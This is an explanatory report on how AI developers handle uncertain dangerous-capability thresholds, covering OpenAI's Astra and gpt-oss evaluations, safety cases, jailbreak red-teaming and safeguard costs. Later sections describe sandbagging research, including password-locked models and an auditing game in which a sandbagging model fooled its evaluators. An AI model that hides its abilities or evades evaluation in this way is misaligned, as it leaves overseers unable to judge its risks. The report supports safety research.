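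The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI gave Astra standard research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel, and told it to break into them. Experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the test build lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra found new flaws and used one to gain higher privileges in less than 12 hours.

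An outside test by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, was less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

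OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but its account describes only two in detail. Whether Astra met the threshold therefore depends partly on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". A stricter reader could have left the model at "cannot rule out". Even so, OpenAI had much better evidence than it had for GPT-5.3-Codex, because Astra had directly demonstrated the dangerous capability at least twice.

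This kind of evidence is much easier to get in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI could let the model attack real software on isolated machines and then report the flaws to the people who could fix them. Nobody could responsibly run the equivalent test with a pathogen. OpenAI also did not need to push Astra to its limit to show that it had crossed the threshold. The tests used OpenAI's standard coding tools, with web access and up to 64 subagents working in parallel, and more elicitation might have revealed further abilities.

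OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, but OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also monitored Astra for unauthorised actions whenever customers used it with tools, which took significant computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned these checks could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

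### Astra's status in biology

OpenAI settled Astra's status in cybersecurity within weeks, but it still had no firm finding in biology more than a year after ChatGPT agent. It again took the precaution of treating the model, Astra, as High in biology, based mainly on four tests, each with a mark derived from expert performance.

| Test | OpenAI's mark | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
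|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four marks, but OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three tests because their scores may no longer distinguish between models. Astra passed the multiple-choice test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which added 16 of the 60 questions to its score. This gives the highest score Astra could have achieved, which is a sensible way to avoid underestimating the model, but it does not show how many of those 16 answers Astra knew. Testing a version of the model without refusals could have helped to show this, and OpenAI used one for several of its tests of the Critical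 threshold.

OpenAI wrote that studies in real laboratories might eventually change its conclusion. For now, its High label covers models of quite different ability. On SecureBio's human pathogens test, GPT-5 scored 53.7% in 2025 and Astra scored 65.9% in 2026, although SecureBio left refused questions out of Astra's score. OpenAI labels both models High but has no firm finding that either crossed the threshold.

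Like Anthropic with CBRN-4, OpenAI still had to rule out a higher threshold after assuming that its model had crossed the lower one. It used four tests of biological design and prediction, three of them new, and Astra scored below the Critical mark on each. Astra came closest when predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. OpenAI called the marks preliminary and said that several had been difficult to set. For the three new tests, it based the marks partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The results support keeping Astra below Critical, but a different panel could reasonably have chosen different marks.

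### What the precaution requires at each company

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one to flag models that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but did not declare that it had reached the critical level.

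When an alert is triggered, Google investigates, and the safeguards depend on what the company finds and plans. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, the policy required ASL-3 safeguards for both the deployed model and the security of its weights.

OpenAI's framework attaches duties to models that "reach" a threshold, which on its own would leave out a model whose status is uncertain. For ChatGPT agent, however, the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises its leadership, recommended treating the model as High capability, and OpenAI then applied the safeguards it would have used for a confirmed case. It has done the same with each of the models described here.

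The effects of assuming a model has crossed a threshold depend as much on the level as on the company. Treating a model as High mainly affected what OpenAI's customers could do with it. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, it had to stop some of its own researchers' work on the model.

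## The case for assuming the threshold is crossed

When ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote that he could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. He still believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards.

### Two unequal mistakes

The main argument is that a missed danger does far more harm than an unneeded safeguard. Protecting a harmless model wastes computing power and staff time and blocks some legitimate questions about biology, whereas someone may use an unprotected dangerous model to start an epidemic. The developer can turn off unneeded safeguards later, but it can't get back stolen weights or instructions that an attacker has saved. So it can make sense to protect a model that has probably not crossed the threshold, as long as the chance that it has is not negligible.

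In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence. She called this kind of precaution essential for reducing the risks of new technologies. Teran consults for the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

The difference in cost only matters if the safeguards would stop an attack, and there is some reason to think they could. According to OpenAI research described by Teran, an attacker would probably have to keep asking the model for help over weeks or months. This gives OpenAI many chances to notice a pattern, so it does not have to catch every dangerous question. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic also concluded that models could contribute to an attack mostly by helping with long processes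 that require repeated interaction. It designed its classifiers to prevent such extended help rather than to block single facts that anyone can look up.

Teran was less sure how well OpenAI's system would work in practice. She asked how robust it was against jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it could detect an attacker and intervene. More testing of the model's biological knowledge would not answer these questions about the safeguards.

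### Slow tests and early practice

Near a threshold, a developer may not get a firm answer before its next model is ready. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. The company could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

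A developer that insists on establishing whether a model has crossed the threshold must either hold the model back for months or release it without the safeguards while testing continues. If it applies the safeguards from the start, the release doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its decision on Claude Opus 4, saying that acting early "simplifies model releases".

This argument is weaker for cybersecurity, where OpenAI reached a firm finding on Astra in less than four weeks. A developer that can get an answer that quickly loses little by waiting.

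Adopting safeguards early also gives a developer time to improve them. Anthropic ran the first version of its jailbreak bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the new classifiers to guard a model that did not need them. The bounty and other tests revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic found ways to fix. When someone discovers a jailbreak, the company can use a language model to generate many variations and then train a classifier to block them. In Anthropic's research, this substantially reduced the success of similar attacks and, to a lesser degree, of different ones. The company aimed to make such fixes within days or weeks.

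Developers also need practice to avoid blocking harmless requests. Between the research stage and the launch, Anthropic reduced the number of harmless requests its classifiers flagged, and it planned to use customer feedback to reduce the number further. A company that waited until it had proved a model dangerous would have to delay the release to find and fix these problems, or do so while the dangerous model was already in use.

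This is an argument for practising early, which a developer can do without assuming anything about the model, as Anthropic did with its bounty on 3.7 Sonnet. But few companies are likely to slow down a product and annoy customers just for practice. A policy that requires safeguards whenever a company can't rule out the danger gives the company a reason to do the work. Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with this effect, and says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard.

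Assuming the threshold is crossed also means that nobody has to train a version of the model for the dangerous task. To estimate the most that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a developer might have to collect examples of expert work on the problem and fine-tune the model on them. Some of its staff would have to handle hazardous information to do this, and if the training succeeded, the developer would have weights that would be more dangerous if they leaked than those of its product.

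Assuming that the model has crossed the threshold avoids this, but the benefit is smaller than it seems. Testers can instead fine-tune on harmless tasks that require similar skills, and both Anthropic and OpenAI still tested versions without refusals, which would also be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards prevent it"

A developer that assumes a model is dangerous can't justify releasing it by saying that it lacks dangerous capabilities, but it can make a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies once mostly showed that they had followed specific design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and 1980s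 led people to question whether this made developers think hard enough about safety. The reader of a safety case presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe enough. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy also put the burden of proof on the developer.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish several arguments that a developer could make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if an attacker had unrestricted access to it. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause one because of the measures around it. Clymer and colleagues compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (inability) or because the robber is in jail (control).

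An inability argument requires a lot of evidence. Testers have to work out what an attacker might do with the model, then design safe tasks that any model able to help with those plans could complete. The model has to fail the tasks even after the testers have fine-tuned it on them, which Anthropic's policy did not clearly require. The developer also has to show that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it. That is difficult because the training examples might be too few or might not show the method the model would use, or the training might go wrong. A very advanced model might also resist the training to hide what it can do. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that researchers did not understand these conditions well.

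They thought tests could provide strong evidence that weak models lack dangerous capabilities, but expected this to stop working as models improved. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. I think this is one of the better arguments for precautionary activation, because a developer that stops arguing that its model lacks these capabilities gives up an argument it would soon be unable to make anyway.

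A control argument holds only if the weights are secure, so a developer that relies on safeguards needs better security as well as better classifiers, as Anthropic's ASL-3 required. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, draws the same distinction between the two arguments and also calls for protecting the weights.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through what a control argument could look like. In their example, a developer has found that its AI assistant could meaningfully help with an attack, so it cannot claim inability. It tries to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a fixed limit:

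1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask.
2. A red team, whose members are paid to get past the safeguards, tries to get useful answers. The developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests they fulfil. It grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.
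3. A separate team estimates how much time attackers would lose to account bans.
4. The developer compares these times with how long novices would be willing to spend on an attack, and estimates how much harm the assistant would add. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The red team continues after release, and the developer estimates how high the risk could rise in the time it would need to respond (one month in the example). If the risk might pass the limit in that time, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

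The developer still has to prove a negative, namely that attackers will not find an easy way around the safeguards. It has to show that its red team is better than the average novice attacker and has enough time, money and motivation. It also has to show that its list of test requests resembles what attackers would ask. These claims can be wrong in much the same way as the claims in an inability argument.

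But the developer has more control over whether the argument succeeds. It can fix a jailbreak that testers find, rerun the evaluation and watch for new attacks after release, whereas more testing can't reverse a finding that the model has a dangerous ability.

A developer that assumes the model is dangerous still does not know how dangerous it is. In the example, the estimate of added harm is based on capability test results and expert judgement. Safeguards that a determined novice could evade in a few weeks might be enough for a model slightly above the threshold but not for a much stronger one. The developer can guess pessimistically at the model's capabilities instead of measuring them, but if the guess is too low, the safeguards may be too weak.

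Anthropic has made an argument of this kind in practice. Its report on the ASL-3 deployment safeguards focuses on universal jailbreaks, so its case for releasing Opus 4 rests largely on how hard such jailbreaks are to find and how quickly the company can respond to them. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues warned that methods for writing AI safety cases were at an early stage, and that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of models with much more dangerous abilities. They also noted an older criticism from other industries, that a safety case can create false confidence because it is so hard to write or review well.

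Developers can practise writing these arguments before they depend on them, just as they can practise using safeguards. Anthropic (2025) did this in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the risk of Opus 4 causing a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic's policy did not yet require the report, because Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold for automated AI research. It expected to need one for later models and asked METR to review this one as a trial.

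### An illustrative decision model

A small calculation can show when it is better to assume that a model has crossed a threshold and when it is better to test first. Suppose that a developer can release the model without extra safeguards, apply them straight away, or run a full test and apply them only if the result is positive. The best choice depends on six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold.
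- *B* is the harm that the safeguards would avert if it has.
- *C* is the cost of the safeguards.
- *E* is the cost of full testing, including any delay.
- *b* is the chance that the test misses a real danger.
- *a* is the chance that the test gives a false alarm for a safe model.

All the numbers below are invented, and *B*, *C* and *E* are in the same arbitrary unit. Nobody could estimate the real values with much confidence, and Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. The calculation is useful only for showing how the quantities affect one another.

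If the developer applies the safeguards straight away, the expected benefit is *p* × *B* and the cost is *C*. If it tests first, it saves *C* whenever the result is negative. A negative result can come from a safe model that the test correctly clears or from a dangerous model that the test misses:

P(negative) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + *p* × *b*

The developer also has to pay for the test, and it suffers the harm from any danger that the test misses. Testing first is therefore better than assuming when:

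P(negative) × *C* > *E* + *p* × *b* × *B*

In all three cases in the table, the safeguards would avert 200 units of harm if the model is dangerous (*B* = 200). The test misses one dangerous model in ten (*b* = 0.1) and gives a false alarm for one safe model in five (*a* = 0.2). The middle columns show the expected benefit minus the expected cost, compared with releasing the model without extra safeguards.

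| Case | Assume | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial chance of danger, cheap safeguards (*p* = 0.3, *C* = 10) | 50 | 49.9 − *E* | Assume, even if testing is free |
| Substantial chance of danger, expensive safeguards (*p* = 0.3, *C* = 100) | −40 | 13 − *E* | Test if *E* is below 13, otherwise do neither |
| Small chance of danger, cheap safeguards (*p* = 0.05, *C* = 10) | 0 | 6.65 − *E* | Test if *E* is below 6.65 |

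In the first case, the chance of a negative result is 0.59, so testing saves an average of 5.9 units of safeguard costs but adds 6 units of expected harm from missed dangers. The developer does slightly better by applying the safeguards regardless of the test result, even if somebody else pays for the test.

This result is close, and it depends heavily on how often the test misses a danger. If the miss rate were 5% instead of 10%, testing would save 5.75 units and add 3 units of harm, so it would be the best choice if it cost less than 2.75 units. A developer that could elicit the model's abilities more reliably might therefore have good reason to test first, although better elicitation would probably make the test more expensive.

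The more a test costs, the smaller the chance of danger, *p*, at which assuming the threshold is crossed becomes better than testing. If safeguards cost 10 and the miss rate is the original one, assuming beats a free test when *p* is above about 30%. That figure falls to about 22% if the test costs 2, and to about 11% if it costs 5. A test that costs more than 6.65 is never the best choice, and the developer should then apply the safeguards if *p* is above 5% and leave them off otherwise.

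In the second case, however, safeguards are so expensive that the developer would spend 100 units to avert an expected 60 units of harm, which is worse than doing nothing. A catastrophe would be much worse than the cost of the safeguards, but that alone doesn't justify them, because the developer pays for them whether or not the model is dangerous. A test is valuable here because it lets the developer avoid that cost in most cases where the model is safe.

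When the chance of danger is small, even safeguards that are easy to apply may not be worth applying to every model. In the third case, the expected benefit of assuming the threshold is crossed exactly equals the burden, and a test that takes fairly little effort does better because it identifies most of the models that need protection.

Assuming the threshold has been crossed is therefore most attractive when the safeguards are a small burden and there is a substantial chance that the model is dangerous. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly that position with Opus 4. It thought there was a substantial probability that the model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and it later described their burden on the company as reasonable. OpenAI's position with Astra was harder, since treating the model as Critical interrupted the company's own research. If the interruption was very disruptive, a few weeks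 of testing to find out whether the model was Critical could easily have been worthwhile.

The calculation leaves out the value of the evidence to anyone else. Clear evidence that a model can help people build weapons could persuade other companies to add safeguards, or governments to require them. Anthropic hoped that crossing its thresholds would have this effect, but found that its own uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for action across the industry. If other developers would respond to a positive result, testing is worth more than the calculation implies, and the company that pays for the test receives only part of the benefit.

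It also treats each decision separately, although a developer will face a similar choice with its next model. Once the developer has built the safeguards, applying them again should cost less, and experience may make them more effective. Both changes favour assuming that the next model has crossed the threshold too. But a developer that skips the full test will have a poorer estimate of *p* for its next decision, and it may know less about how far the model is from a higher threshold, where the safeguards could cost much more.

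## The case for measuring the upper bound

A developer that only assumes its model is dangerous does not know how much protection the model needs. OpenAI's High label in biology covers both GPT-5 and the considerably stronger Astra, so the same safeguards could easily be stricter than GPT-5 needs or too weak for Astra. A developer that has tested both models as thoroughly as it can knows roughly how much each could help an attacker, and can keep its strictest safeguards for the model that needs them. Scientists would benefit too, because classifiers would block fewer of their legitimate questions.

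Measuring the upper bound also gives outsiders evidence they can check. When a company announces that it can't rule out a danger, they learn what it decided but much less about whether the danger is real. If the company publishes how hard it tried to get the model's best performance, what the model scored and how experts do on the same tasks, outsiders can dispute each step. Anthropic found that it is hard to persuade governments and rival companies to act without such evidence.

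Precautionary activation also requires safeguards that the developer can activate. For some releases there are hardly any.

### Releases that nobody can protect afterwards

Once a developer publishes the weights of a model, making it open-weight, anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. The developer loses its classifiers, monitoring and account bans, because these depend on running the model on its own computers. The model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train that away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

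OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access.

Assuming that an open model has crossed the threshold means deciding not to publish it. A developer that wants to publish has to show that the model would stay below the threshold after any modification an attacker could make. Developers of earlier open models reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, but refusal rates are a poor guide to what a modified version could do. On OpenAI's long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored above the expert baseline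 of about 20%.

Stolen weights raise the same problem, but a developer can reduce the risk of theft with better security, whereas an open release makes the weights available to everyone on the first day.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company acted as attackers to find out how capable the model was compared with those people could already use, and how much an attacker could add by fine-tuning it. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, a way to collect data on harmful tasks and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

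The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. The team then tried to make one version as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges. It left out AI self-improvement, the third field in OpenAI's framework, because the model was not close to the framework's "High" threshold in that field.

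The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High in both fields. The table combines results from the study and the model card.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Lower |
| Hands-on biology knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% by consensus | Between the two | One point higher in the study, lower in the model card |
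| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Median 42%, upper mark 54% | Below both | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below | Lower |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | Little or no gain from the training | Three points lower |
| Simulated networks, without hints | None | 0% | Same |

SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with two other open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out during the study. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

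Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do with open models in biology, but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

The cybersecurity result is the more convincing of the two. Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither helped much with hacking. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the trained model did not try to browse on 74% of its attempts. The trained model mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The team also tried other training and sampling methods, and none added more than four percentage points.

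In biology, the conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with o3. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it described its earlier models as already close to High, so a model that is no better than o3 may still be only slightly below that threshold. The model fell short most clearly in finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that skill. OpenAI received an outside recommendation to drop the published-protocol test from its thresholds because the test covered real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, and the new test with unpublished protocols supported the same conclusion.

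Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. The comparison therefore probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens the claim that it added little. But Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on that comparison alone. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last open one, a series of releases could reach High or Critical without any one of them looking like a large step.

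OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked highly urgent. For example, it added training data on protocol errors and tested stronger scaffolding in cybersecurity. METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI had told METR to propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so METR could suggest improvements to the study but could not ask for a much larger one.

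### Opposite labels in the same week

In the same week, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution but did not give the fine-tuned gpt-oss that label, although the two models had roughly similar scores. SecureBio had found GPT-5 only about as capable as o3, and so was the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because nobody had trained GPT-5 to be as dangerous as possible, and it might have scored higher if they had. But the main explanation is probably that the High label would have had different consequences for each model. GPT-5 ran on OpenAI's own servers, and the company had built safeguards for ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier. Calling GPT-5 High was relatively easy, and OpenAI could reconsider later. Calling gpt-oss High would have meant withholding it or releasing it without the safeguards the label required. OpenAI therefore had much more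 reason to find out whether gpt-oss was below the threshold.

A less charitable but accurate reading is that OpenAI chose, for each model, the method that allowed it to release that model. But the gpt-oss study could have found that the fine-tuned model matched the experts on laboratory protocols, which would have made it hard for OpenAI to publish the weights.

The fact that an open release is permanent is also a reason to be cautious about the test result. OpenAI could correct a mistake about GPT-5 in either direction, but it could never recall gpt-oss. A developer planning an open release needs to measure the model and find that it falls comfortably below the threshold.

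### What would make it an upper bound

The gpt-oss model card describes the biology tests as "designed to test the upper-bound capabilities of the model". In the chapter on cybersecurity, it warns that the results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI tried to get the highest scores it could, but a score only shows that the model can do at least that much.

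To call the result a ceiling, a developer must also argue that attackers won't do much better than the testers. OpenAI had a good argument about resources, because it used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. Wallace and colleagues also note that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. The High threshold in biology concerns novices, so the testers were much more capable than the people they were worried about.

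However, someone more skilled than a novice can do the training and publish the result, as people have done with uncensored models. For open weights, the relevant attacker is therefore the most capable person willing to share a modified version, together with everyone who might download it.

Testers can also check whether scores have stopped rising. OpenAI had the biology model answer the same questions many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't help. If scores level off at about the same point under several methods, it is more plausible that the model is near its limit.

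Repeated attempts at hacking were different, because an attacker needs only one success. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts with this formula:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, where *m* = *k*^*α*

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts were independent, *α* would be 1 and *m* would be the number of attempts. A smaller *α* means the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each new attempt adds less to the overall chance of success. As an invented example, if *p* is 5%, twelve attempts give a 46% chance of at least one success when they are independent, but only about 16% when *α* is 0.5.

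By fitting the formula to the professional challenges, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably could not. So the upper bound depends on the attacker's situation, even when the model's weights are fixed.

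The study also left some methods untried. The training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of real zero-days. The team did not use the more elaborate scaffolds that divide work among subagents, which had helped in other research. It also did not restore the biological information that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though this may not matter much. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data for gpt-oss, but once both models had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced this way.

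No one can test a model with methods that don't exist yet, but a developer that runs its own model can test it again when better methods appear and tighten the safeguards if necessary. After an open release, the conclusion that the model is below the threshold has to hold for as long as people keep copies. The best protection is a margin below the threshold that is larger than later methods are likely to add. For gpt-oss, the margin was wide in cybersecurity, where the model could not complete a single simulated attack without hints. It was narrower in biology, so the claim to have found a ceiling there is weaker.

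### Recovering ability that a model does not show

A model may have an ability that it doesn't use during a test. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model conceals what it can do. A developer could cause it by accident if training hides a dangerous skill instead of removing it. Somebody could also train a model to fool evaluators, or an advanced model might underperform to serve its own goals. The testers would then see a low score and might not notice anything suspicious.

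In an early experiment, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could recover abilities they had deliberately hidden in models (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). Using tasks that included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, they trained fairly small models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they fine-tuned the locked models without using the password.

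For tasks that required a long answer, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. When a weaker model had written them, the locked model outperformed that model but often remained far below its own real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. They also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, which often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. In mathematics it succeeded so rarely that there was little to reward.

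If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the best human experts, nobody can write a demonstration good enough to elicit it. This is a serious limit for upper-bound elicitation because it applies especially to the models that people worry about most.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later ran a harder experiment with FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. The second team had to work out which models were hiding abilities.

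In the first round, the second team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. After 160 hours, it classified only one of the five models correctly. It was confident that just one model, Cedar, was fit to deploy, but Cedar was one of the two that were sandbagging. In the second round, the team had 80 hours and could also train the models. It detected Cedar's sandbagging but still classified only two of the five correctly.

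Training worked much better for recovering hidden abilities than for identifying which models had hidden them. When the team fine-tuned Cedar on one correct demonstration of a test task, written by a stronger model, Cedar regained its hidden performance on that task. The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks, and the team ran out of time to train it on one during the game. When the researchers did so afterward, Oak's hidden performance also returned.

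Two easier kinds of training did not reliably reveal hidden skills. Training the models not to refuse recovered none, and training on other tasks could miss the skill in a model like Oak, which hid only one. On this evidence, a developer that did only the minimum fine-tuning in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy could miss a hidden skill that fine-tuning on the dangerous task would have revealed.

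Training also raised the scores of some honest models. One of them gained ten percentage points on a set of science questions, so the second team continued to suspect it of sandbagging on them. This is less of a problem for a developer that only wants to know the most its model can do, not whether the model was hiding anything. But training can teach a model something new. Training improved Oak by about 35 points, although its password unlocked only 13. Several models learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly from one example, because their opponent always made the same moves. Overestimating a model's abilities is safer than missing a danger, but it could lead a developer to protect the model more heavily than it needs.

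Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove any sandbagging, at least for now. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities strategically. Their tasks had clear right answers, unlike much of the work of planning an attack. They could also use demonstrations from a stronger model, which the developer of the world's strongest model can't do.

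Later research has found methods that need fewer resources, but these limits remain. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to recover hidden performance by changing a model's internal activity while it runs. The method worked as well as fine-tuning on the test models, but it needs an honest version of the model to copy from, and finding one outside an experiment is an open problem. Detection has not become reliable either. In its review of earlier work, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that detectors which read a model's internal activity vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception.

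It is unclear how much of this applies to released models. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but the institute had not yet found evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. For most models so far, low scores therefore probably result more from too little effort by testers than from concealment by the model.

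### Testing under the EU Code of Practice

Developers that sell models in Europe may not be free to choose between assuming and testing. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

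Companies that sign the Code commit to estimating how likely and how severe each systemic risk is. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists only two exemptions from outside evaluation. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator.

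Neither exemption covers a company that has only assumed its model is dangerous. If the article is right, a signatory that applied strong safeguards as a precaution would still need an outside evaluation. It would also have to estimate the risk, and an assumption about which side of a threshold the model is on is a poor basis for an estimate. The exemption for similar models depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, so a company has to test its model before claiming that exemption.

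## What each course costs, and whether the safeguards hold

A company that signs the EU Code has to pay for some testing whichever course it takes. The precautionary course adds the cost of safeguards, while upper-bound elicitation adds the cost of much more intensive testing. Developers have published much better cost figures for safeguards than for elicitation. Safeguards have also become far cheaper to run since Anthropic activated ASL-3.

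### What the classifiers cost to run

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not ask for. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the first version. One language model checked each prompt, and a second checked the answer as Claude wrote it and cut it off if it looked harmful. Running both increased the computation needed to answer users by 23.7% and raised Claude's refusal rate in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

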